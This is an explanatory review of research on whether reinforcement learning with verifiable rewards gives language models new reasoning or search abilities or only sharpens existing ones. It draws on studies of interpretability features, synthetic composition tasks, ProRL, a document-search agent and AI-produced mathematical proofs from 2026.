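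The paper describes four of these features. One responds to "The final answer is" followed by a boxed answer. The others respond to openings such as "Identify the condition", to the phrase "we can write", and to words such as "test" and "using". These are ordinary ways of writing out a solution. The model already scored about 65% on MATH-500 before training, so it was almost certainly familiar with at least some of them.

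The reasoning score is also a poor test of whether a feature is new. It is roughly a feature's share of all activity on reasoning words minus its share on other words. A feature that accounts for 0.2% of the activity on both kinds of words scores zero. If its share on reasoning words then rises to 0.3%, it appears to be new, even though it was already active. The researchers also trained their autoencoder only on the final checkpoint, so its dictionary may describe earlier versions of the model less well.

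The number of new features doesn't track ability either. Training only on problems that the base model had failed eight times in a row produced 35 features that did not emerge with easier problems, compared with four for problems of medium difficulty. But the hard problems raised the average test score only from 30.9% to 31.9%, while the medium ones raised it to 38.1%. According to the paper, many of the 35 may be statistical artifacts.

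| Study | Model | Steps examined | Method | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0–600 | Autoencoder trained on all checkpoints | Stronger formatting features |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 200–2,600 | Probes for planted errors | At the answer, not in the reasoning |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2–58 | Autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint | 13 features with rising scores |

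The findings conflict less than the conclusions. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps and mostly involved formatting. The 13 features appeared in a 58-step run, and the four described in the paper are mostly solution phrases. The step counts aren't strictly comparable, because the amount of data per step can differ, but both studies may have captured a model quickly settling into a way of presenting its work. A steady signal for arithmetic errors is compatible with that. All three models are small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't look for a search procedure in any of them.

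### Looking for a search circuit

A *circuit* is a set of network parts that together produce a particular behavior. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have looked for a planning or search circuit in the same language model both before and after reinforcement learning. Such a comparison would be the most direct test of whether training creates new search circuits.

The closest work is *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), which traced circuits of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. During GRPO, heads were added and dropped as the reward fluctuated, and few of the added heads remained at the end. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways.

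However, Park and colleagues found the circuits by contrasting the openings of answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine". This picks out parts of the model that affect how an answer starts, which may have nothing to do with search. Some of the "emergent" heads also affected the model's answers before training. When Park and colleagues halved the activity of one group of heads in the model before training, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one, while its score on an easier test rose.

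Other researchers have studied planning without comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines models of different sizes on tasks such as choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probing a model for its planned route through a grid, both before and after the model reasons.

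Work on a game-playing agent that pushes boxes to targets gives a better idea of what to look for, although the agent is not a language model. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists signs of internal planning in this agent. Probes should be able to read the effects of moves several steps ahead. The agent should also revise a plan when a route is blocked, and extend plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

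A reasoning model may do much of its searching in the text it writes rather than inside the network. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that had learned from examples to plan in two ways, by writing a single plan or by comparing two. Reinforcement learning trained it to combine them, so that it wrote one plan, predicted the outcome, and wrote another only if it predicted that the first would fail. In this case, training built a search procedure from formats the model had already learned, but the study examined the written plans, not the network.

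A direct test could use Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Researchers would look for the parts of the trained network that represent an attempt's total, detect that it misses the target and trigger another attempt. They would then disrupt each part to see whether the model still tried again. If the base model already had the whole circuit, training would only have made its use more reliable. If the base model had the parts but a failed check did not trigger a new attempt, training would have connected them. A necessary part with no counterpart in the base model would be evidence that training created new machinery.

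## Controlled tasks where the starting ability is known

Nobody can list everything that Qwen or Llama learned from trillions of tokens of text. When one of these models seems to gain an ability during reinforcement learning, its base model may already have had that ability, or most of the skills it combines. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing tasks that no pretraining text could have covered. Others train small models from scratch and control all their training data.

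### Nested functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task from 25 short functions that change a string of letters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't guess what a function did from its name.

They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They first showed the model the definitions and collected its correct answers to problems with a single function. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these answers, so it had to learn what each function name meant. After that, the model never saw a definition again.

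The team then used reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward to train one copy of the model on single functions (level 1) and another on pairs of nested functions (level 2). The test functions did not appear in this second stage, but the model had learned each of them in the first.

A level-2 problem might apply func_16, which removes repeated neighboring letters, to "tiheass" and then append the reverse of the result. The first step gives "tiheas", and the second gives "tiheassaehit". Swapping the steps gives "tiheasaehit", and stopping after the first gives "tiheas", so the final answer shows whether the model applied both steps in the right order. A level-3 problem might then remove the vowels, leaving "thssht".

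| Second stage of training | Accuracy at level 2 | Accuracy at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on level 1 | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct level-2 answers | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on level 2 | 64% | 27% |

Learning the individual functions was not enough for the model to combine them reliably. After practising on single functions, it got about 90% of level-1 problems right. If joining two functions had added no difficulty, it would have solved about 81% of level-2 problems (90% of 90%). On level-3 problems, more than half of its answers ignored the nesting, and most of the rest misread it. After reinforcement learning on level 2, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes were slips in applying a single function.

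On hard problems, the gains also grew with the number of samples, unlike in the crossing curves described earlier. At level 5, a model trained on levels 1 and 2 led its starting model by 4 points with one sample and by about 25 with 1,024. On problems at levels 1 and 2, which the starting model could often solve within a few tries, the lead shrank with more samples, as it usually does. The same training therefore looked like sharpening on easy problems and like a new ability on hard ones.

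The new ability looks like composition only. A model that handles each function correctly 80% of the time would score 64% on two functions, as the trained model did, 51% on three and 41% on four. The trained model did worse than this on the longer problems, scoring 27% on three functions and about 15% on four, so there is no sign of an extra procedure that helped it.

Reinforcement learning may also have restored a skill that narrow fine-tuning had suppressed, rather than created a new one. The first stage trained Llama on 116,000 answers about single functions, and afterwards it treated most nested problems as if they had only one function. Llama can write code, so it could probably follow nested functions before that stage. The fine-tuning control is some evidence against this explanation, because training on correct level-2 answers should also have restored the skill, but it hardly helped.

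But the control doesn't show which feature of reinforcement learning mattered. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely and draws new samples at every step, while the fine-tuned model learned only from correct answers that the team collected in rounds. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar comparison on a task that models solve in small rewriting steps. Fine-tuning on successes led to many shortcuts, a lot of them invalid, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid combinations of steps that the model could reuse.

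Yuan and colleagues also found that the skill carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle from earlier sections. They first taught a model the basics of both tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the string functions alone. Its accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. Training on single functions raised it only to about 20%, and a model without the Countdown basics failed completely. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to combine particular pairs of functions, perhaps just to work through a problem in parts and carry each result forward.

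### Training on the parts or on the whole

In mathematics, too, practice on separate skills rarely teaches a model to combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated problems from 40 templates. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another model already tuned to follow instructions, on 1,000 problems that each needed one of two skills, then tested it on problems that needed both.

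One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. Training did not improve performance on this combination. In another pair, accuracy on a problem about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, but combined problems in most pairs gained about 6 points or less. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one reduced the gain.

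This is a harder kind of combination than nesting functions, where the problem shows which function comes first and where its output goes. In the polynomial problem, the model has to recognise that an idea from its training on whole-number problems also applies to polynomials. Sun and colleagues avoided combinations that a model could solve by using one skill and then the other.

Even so, both studies found that rewarding skills separately is a poor way to teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks worked better, because it also improved the separate skills.

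*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Among models with 4 billion parameters, the one trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% for the one trained on single problems. With 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These models could already solve many of the chains, though, so part of the gain may simply be better reliability.

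Reinforcement learning may also need a starting model that can already combine skills a little. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in a finite number system, where the model either evaluates a function or works backwards from its output. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if the fine-tuning had covered only the separate parts.

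*Select and Improve* notes that its findings seem to conflict with the string-function results, where the model learned to join functions without worked examples of joining. The difficulty of the training problems could explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on level 2 problems, which their starting model sometimes solved. If each answer had a 10% chance of being correct, for example, 81% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. Chains of three to five parts may have produced too few correct answers for the model to learn from, as in the 20-step example in the theory section.

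### Learning tasks with no initial successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way to train a model on problems it had never solved. The problems were puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. One kind of part removes the color at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that color. Another kind adds a color to the end.

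The researchers invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was again already tuned. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 tries at each.

The model failed all 12,800 attempts, so we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,300. Ordinary GRPO stalled. Each training step used 768 answers, so even at a success rate of 1 in 4,300, only about one step in six would have contained a correct program.

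The extra signal was partial credit. The checker runs each program on several test tapes, and the researchers temporarily rewarded the share of tests it passed. A program that passes six of ten tests and one that passes three are both wrong, but they earn different rewards, so the model can learn from the difference. Used alone, this reward soon stopped helping. After about 100 steps, fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.

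The team then switched back to the right-or-wrong reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Accuracy then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. Researchers call such a sudden jump after a long plateau *grokking*. The plateau is easier to understand as a wait for rare successes. Even if only one program in 10,000 were correct, 450 steps would produce about 35 correct programs for GRPO to reinforce.

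Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's partial-credit score rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Practice on another puzzle family could replace partial credit, but only if it had something in common with the target family. After some basic puzzles, one model practised matching repeated color patterns and then mastered the target family. Another practised reading the colors as binary digits and comparing the result with a number. Those puzzles were about as difficult as the pattern-matching ones, but the second model made little progress on the target family. This suggests that the first model reused specific pattern-matching skills.

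A third way to produce the first successes is to show the model worked solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew 256 answers per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then applied GRPO, and ran this process three times. Across five starting models, it raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 points, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The process used only 60 worked solutions, but because of them the gain can't be credited to outcome rewards alone.

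### Controlling what the model read

Even when a task is invented, the rest of the model's training is unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, set in places such as a zoo or a school. Each problem required two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems from different difficulty ranges.

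A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which excludes the lucky guesses that complicate other studies. On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, and the starting model could still solve some problems of that length. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not produce the same gain.

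Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but succeeds at least once in many tries. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found so little extension in competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily.

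The model also needed some familiarity with the subject matter. In another experiment, pretraining covered one setting fully but included only the simplest, two-operation problems from a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model failed to learn it. At 1%, it learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. One percent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million, so the model had practised the basics many times.

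The team also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On problems just beyond the pretraining range, spending most of it on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On the hardest problems, it was better to spend most of it on reinforcement learning, after some mid-training. Mid-training seems to supply worked examples that reinforcement learning then extends to longer problems.

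Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used more realistic text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised one-sample accuracy on primary-school word problems from about 2% to 18%, and it also raised pass@32.

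When the team first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, the familiar pattern returned, and reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that sharpening results from the fine-tuning stage, because the model has already been trained on solutions to the questions used in reinforcement learning.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the same narrowing in models trained directly from base models. Thirty-two samples are also too few to settle the matter, since some curves in that study crossed only after hundreds of samples. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some of Bansal and colleagues' runs did not improve at all, and their figures for this early stage include only the runs that worked.

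On harder mathematics, reinforcement learning helped the early copies less. Pretraining data mattered a great deal, as it did in the zoo problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining made the gains from reinforcement learning much larger. A model four times the size started from a higher score, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger.

### Knowing when to use a pattern

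Countdown puzzles have several possible routes to an answer, so they can show more about search than nested functions can. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each solution as a tree showing which numbers the model combines first. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers.

The models then solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 tries. The researchers also removed every puzzle whose solution had the form $A/B+C$ or a longer form built from it, but the smallest model still learned to use these forms.

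The base model could already write such expressions, so the trained model hadn't invented them. But the base model almost never wrote them for a puzzle that needed them, even when the team gave it 512 times the training budget. The trained model had mainly learned to recognise when a form was useful. This fits the steering experiments described earlier, in which a base model improved when a trained model chose which kind of step to take.

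Some forms remained difficult. Consider the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, which has the solution

$$\frac{8}{3-\frac{8}{3}} = 24$$

The denominator equals 1/3, which looks useless unless the solver already plans to divide 8 by it. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when its answer divided one number by a combination of the other three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another pair. The largest model's scores were closer together, at 80% and 91%.

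Park and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in looking ahead, because the model has to write the division sign before the complicated part that follows. The difficulty did not appear when they fine-tuned a model on worked examples instead, so the puzzles alone don't cause it. A thorough search through possible expressions would not be affected by which side of the division sign was more complicated, so the trained models probably used learned habits that favored some forms over others.

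### Problems that need a different method

A general search procedure should also help when a familiar method stops working. *OMEGA* tests this with problems that look like the training problems but need a different method. One training problem asks how many different five-letter words can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. The natural method is to count the words separately for each possible number of Cs.

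The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from three letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. Taking all $3^n$ words and removing the three that use a single letter leaves $3^n - 3$, which is 240 for words of length five. This is much easier than listing cases.

Reinforcement learning improved the models' accuracy on familiar problems but left it near zero on most others. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one kind of test problem, but when Sun and colleagues read the solutions, they found that the model still used its old method and solved only the versions simple enough for it.

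In one case, training even lowered accuracy. The starting model solved about 70% of the unusual problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows it contains), but only about 40% after training on ordinary ones. It had apparently come to rely more on a method that worked in training.

Results on harder versions of the same problem were mixed. Accuracy rose by 53 points in logic puzzles but only 8 in geometry. For highest common factors, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3% after training on levels one to four.

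*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a similar limit in programming. The researchers trained a model to write simulations of balls bouncing inside polygons, using six basic kinds of problem and a right-or-wrong reward. On problems that combined features the model had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity, its accuracy rose from almost zero to 60% to 70%. This is much higher than the accuracy on combined problems in *OMEGA*. The researchers suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge pieces of code. But accuracy stayed near zero on problems that require a different insight, where special starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path forever.

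These failures show that new methods did not appear without a reward for them. They don't rule out that a model could learn the methods if training rewarded them, since rewarding a model for answers it reaches by counting cases reinforces counting cases. *OMEGA* also used only 1,000 training problems per experiment. The results are still some evidence against the strongest account of reinforcement learning, in which a model acquires a general way of generating and testing approaches. Such a model should sometimes have switched methods when its usual one failed.

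### Composition or a new search procedure

In most of these experiments, the outcome depends on whether the model already has the separate skills, whether training rewards it for combining them, and whether some attempts earn more reward than others. When any of these was missing, training usually failed. A model without the Countdown basics gained nothing from learning to nest functions, practice on separate skills did little for most combined problems in *OMEGA*, and the Manufactoria model stalled until it received partial credit. The bouncing-ball programs are an exception, because the model learned to combine features without practising the combinations.

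The composition account predicts that pattern. However, several of the tasks could not have revealed a new search procedure even if training had created one. A nested function and a word problem about a zoo each have only one route to the answer, so the model has nothing to search through.

Chess does require search. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to reason by writing out a tree of possible moves branch by branch, followed by the best line. They built the example trees from several continuations of a game sampled from a pretrained model. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if it played every move of the solution correctly.

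On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it went beyond sharpening and sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before. It also strengthened some wrong moves, and for the larger models the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 tries stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. The models may have become better at choosing which branches to explore or at judging where those branches led. But reinforcement learning didn't create the search procedure itself, because the models had already learned from fine-tuning to write out a tree of moves and pick a line from it.

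Manufactoria is the hardest case for the composition account to explain, since the model went from 12,800 failures to solving every test puzzle. But a factory that checks for a color pattern works much like a finite-state machine, a standard computer science model of a device that tracks how much of a pattern has appeared so far. The model had very probably read about such machines in pretraining, so it may have learned to build a familiar kind of machine in an unfamiliar language. The help it got from other pattern-matching puzzles supports this explanation. The test scores show that its programs worked, but not whether it found them by a new kind of search.

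## Longer training, tool-using agents and frontier systems

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues, for example, ran GRPO for 450 steps. The long plateau before the model solved the factory puzzles suggests that some abilities take longer than that to appear, so short runs could miss them.

### ProRL and its re-test

The best-known long run is ProRL, which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia described in 2025. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so it could already reason at length. The second version trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. A follow-up paper lists settings of 512 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which would make about 25 million graded answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero,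 a model about 450 times larger.

As in R1-Zero's training, the team repeatedly replaced the reference copy with the latest model. They also discarded questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. They reported that the trained model always solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many answers they drew from it, which sharpening can't easily explain.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested the released model again with far more samples. Some of the puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated problems that ProRL had also used in training:

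| Puzzle | Starting model, one try | ProRL, one try | Most tries | Starting model, most tries | ProRL, most tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| BoxNet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

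In graph coloring, the model must color a set of points so that no two connected points share a color. With 16 tries, the starting model solved 4% of the 20-point puzzles and ProRL solved all of them, so a researcher who stopped there would probably have reported a new ability. With 4,096 tries, the starting model solved 90%. (Its score rose from 41% at 1,024 tries to 76% at 2,048. Independent tries should give at most about 65%, so luck or a change in the sampling may have affected the later figures.)

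BoxNet, a planning puzzle, is better evidence of new coverage, because ProRL was still well ahead after 16,384 tries. But gains like this were rare. Across 3,404 other questions in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model had missed and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics.

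Some of the gains on puzzles came from learning the required format. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often gave a good answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters or a fraction in a different notation. ProRL had practised on these puzzles and usually used the right form. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more forms. The figures in the table already include these changes, so they don't show how much the changes reduced the original gap.

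Format can't explain everything, though. In one try, the starting model solved 14% of the standard graph-coloring puzzles, 10% of those with 15 points and none of those with 20. With 64 tries, it solved 100%, 84% and 19%. If format were the main obstacle, the number of points should hardly matter. The decline looks more like small mistakes adding up over a longer solution. In that case, ProRL's near-perfect scores would come from making each step more reliable. Wu and colleagues suggest the same explanation but haven't tested it.

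Long training doesn't widen coverage by itself. Wu and colleagues also tracked a more ordinary run from the same starting model, in which coverage on a set of olympiad problems with 256 tries fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. The model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 early in the run, and by the end it had gained five and lost 61.

ProRL's own progress also stalled. In a follow-up, *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the 3,000-step model for another 535 steps, which raised its average scores in mathematics, programming and puzzles by less than one point each. When they sampled 512 answers per question instead of 16, 191 steps raised the three scores by 1.3, 2.2 and 1.8 points.

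If a model solves a question once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a success and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. But for the same total number of answers, larger groups cover fewer questions, so they don't find more rare successes overall. Liu and colleagues argue that larger groups mainly make updates steadier. They compared single-answer success rates, which can't show whether the extra training let the model solve new problems.

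### Gains on puzzles outside the training

A model can improve at BoxNet without thousands of training steps or any training on BoxNet itself. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a true base model, for 200 steps on mathematics alone. Its coverage of BoxNet at 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

On one BoxNet puzzle, the base model failed all 1,024 times and the trained model succeeded 749 times. The researchers compared an answer from each model. Both were in a valid format, so format doesn't explain the difference. Training didn't reward any BoxNet answers, so something the model learned from mathematics must have helped.

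On most tasks, however, training raised accuracy with one try and lowered coverage at 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the change on one programming test. Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first picks a method and then carries it out, and that training changes how often it picks each method. Their theory explains both the gains and the losses without requiring a new method. Training on mathematics raises coverage of BoxNet if it favors a method that BoxNet also needs, and lowers coverage of another task if it favors a method that doesn't work there.

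To check whether methods really changed, a language model sorted answers to 240 questions by method, with 16 answers per question from the base model and 16 from the trained model. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

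In one programming problem, for example, the base model always compared positions pair by pair, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 answers. Binary search is a textbook technique, so training had made the model apply a known method where it rarely or never had before. Sixteen answers are too few to distinguish "rarely" from "never", because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing among them.

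### A search agent that needs fewer attempts

If reinforcement learning works by composition, it should produce larger gains on long tasks, and agents that use tools may take dozens or hundreds of steps. *KARL* (2026), by Databricks AI Research, describes an agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. The team started with GLM 4.5 Air, which its developers had already tuned, and trained it with reinforcement learning on questions that the model had generated from the documents.

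One version learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts. After three rounds of training, the best of two reports it wrote scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the starting model. The team takes this to mean that the trained version solved problems in two attempts that the starting model could not solve in 16.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, because reports earn partial credit. Questions require about seven facts on average, so one more fact is worth about 14 points out of 100. Training raised the score for a single report from 66 to 85, or about 1.3 more facts. The agent could have achieved this by writing slightly fuller reports on all 65 test questions, without answering any that the starting model had completely failed. Sixteen attempts are also very few, as the graph-coloring puzzles showed.

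The team trained another version on questions with a single correct answer, such as identifying a person from several clues. They left out the generated questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the model solved 37% of these excluded questions in some of its 16 attempts.

This is closer to a test of new abilities, but it does not control for luck, because the team did not report a second set of attempts by the starting model. If that model's true success rate on each of these questions were one in 35, another 16 attempts would also have solved 37% of them.

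Other experiments in *KARL* show that the starting model often searched until it reached the 200-step limit without settling on an answer, while the trained agent stopped much sooner. This is similar to the improvement in finishing that Yang found in mathematics and physics.

The agent also has to summarise its earlier searches when its history grows too long. The team tested each model in each role, with the following accuracy:

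| Model doing the searching | Starting model writes summaries | Trained model writes summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the model that wrote the summaries produced 10 of the 13 points of improvement, while replacing only the model that searched produced two. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from keeping the right information in the summaries, which the starting model could already do, but less well.

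The agent became better at exploring in some ways. After two rounds of training on both tasks, it found 37% more distinct documents in the same number of searches. The version trained only on biomedical reports improved on some other tasks, such as listing everything that meets a condition, but it scored 42.2 on the clue questions, slightly below the starting model's 44.7. If it had learned a general search procedure, it should have improved on the clue questions too.

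Both models used the same search tool, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But an attempt can fail because the search engine misses a document, which makes failures harder to interpret. The team partly avoided this problem by looking at 87 questions for which every model had found all the necessary documents. Accuracy on these rose from 53% to 71%, so the trained agent also made better use of the evidence it found.

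### Computing power at the laboratories

Leading companies train much larger models than these, and they publish little about how much of their computing power goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported using about 101,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) for R1-Zero, roughly 4% of the 2.7 million or so it used to pretrain the base model. In December 2025, the company said that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2, which can include more than reinforcement learning, had used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining.

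In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance changes with computing power. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Cheng and colleagues derived similar curves from their theory of method selection, but these predicted later performance better for some tasks and training data than for others. Such curves can show when a training recipe will stop improving a score, but not whether the improvement comes from new procedures.

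Giving reinforcement learning a larger share of computing power doesn't mean it accounts for an equally large share of what the model learns. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas all the right-or-wrong marks used to train R1-Zero would fit in less than one megabyte. Still, a model can learn a great deal from a small amount of feedback. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, reached a superhuman level by playing 4.9 million games against itself, with no human examples. But it had a built-in tree search that suggested better moves at every turn, and GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, has no such search.

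The most useful evidence would be a comparison of a frontier model with its own base model over thousands of samples. No leading lab seems to have published one. The closest result in the studies covered here is the preliminary test of Magistral-Medium that Yue and colleagues mentioned in their talk.

Outside researchers could test R1-Zero, because DeepSeek released its weights and those of its base model. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 30 problems, at 10,000 tokens per answer, would take about 300 million tokens per model. This test would extend the evidence to a much larger model, but R1-Zero is nearly two years old and had far less reinforcement learning than some later systems.

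### The proofs of autumn 2026

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release, in October 2026, of 372 mathematical results produced by much larger systems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

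Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here spreads information over a long string so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places. According to Moshkovitz, this code differs from the long code and the short code, two constructions familiar to researchers.

An earlier result looks more like composition. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

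These results show that AI systems can produce mathematics that is not in their training text. But a model does not necessarily need a new search procedure to produce a construction that is new to mathematicians. A base model can also write sentences and formulas that nobody has written before, and some of them may be valuable if there is a way to identify them.

Pretraining probably supplied much of the background knowledge. Moshkovitz said the proof refers to a lot of previous work, and human researchers were making progress in the same area. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

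The systems may also make a very large number of attempts. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on one major problem and built on earlier human research. If a model finds the key idea once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will produce it about ten times, and the public will see the proof without learning the success rate.

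Noam Brown of OpenAI says of an earlier set of results that the company had also tried other major problems without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The published proofs therefore show that the systems can solve some problems, but not how often they succeed.

Checking makes it even harder to tell what reinforcement learning contributed. If a proof needs 200 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 0.2% chance of completing it in one attempt, while a model that is right 99.5% of the time has a 37% chance. Training that made this difference would look like a huge advance. But if a checker could reject each wrong step immediately, the weaker model would finish the proof in about 206 attempted steps, barely more than the stronger model's 201.

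Real proofs are more complicated than this. A valid step can still lead nowhere, and no checker can determine whether an unfamiliar construction will be useful 50 pages later. Reinforcement learning may help most by teaching a model which ideas are worth pursuing and when to give up on them, but the finished proof doesn't show whether training helped in this way.

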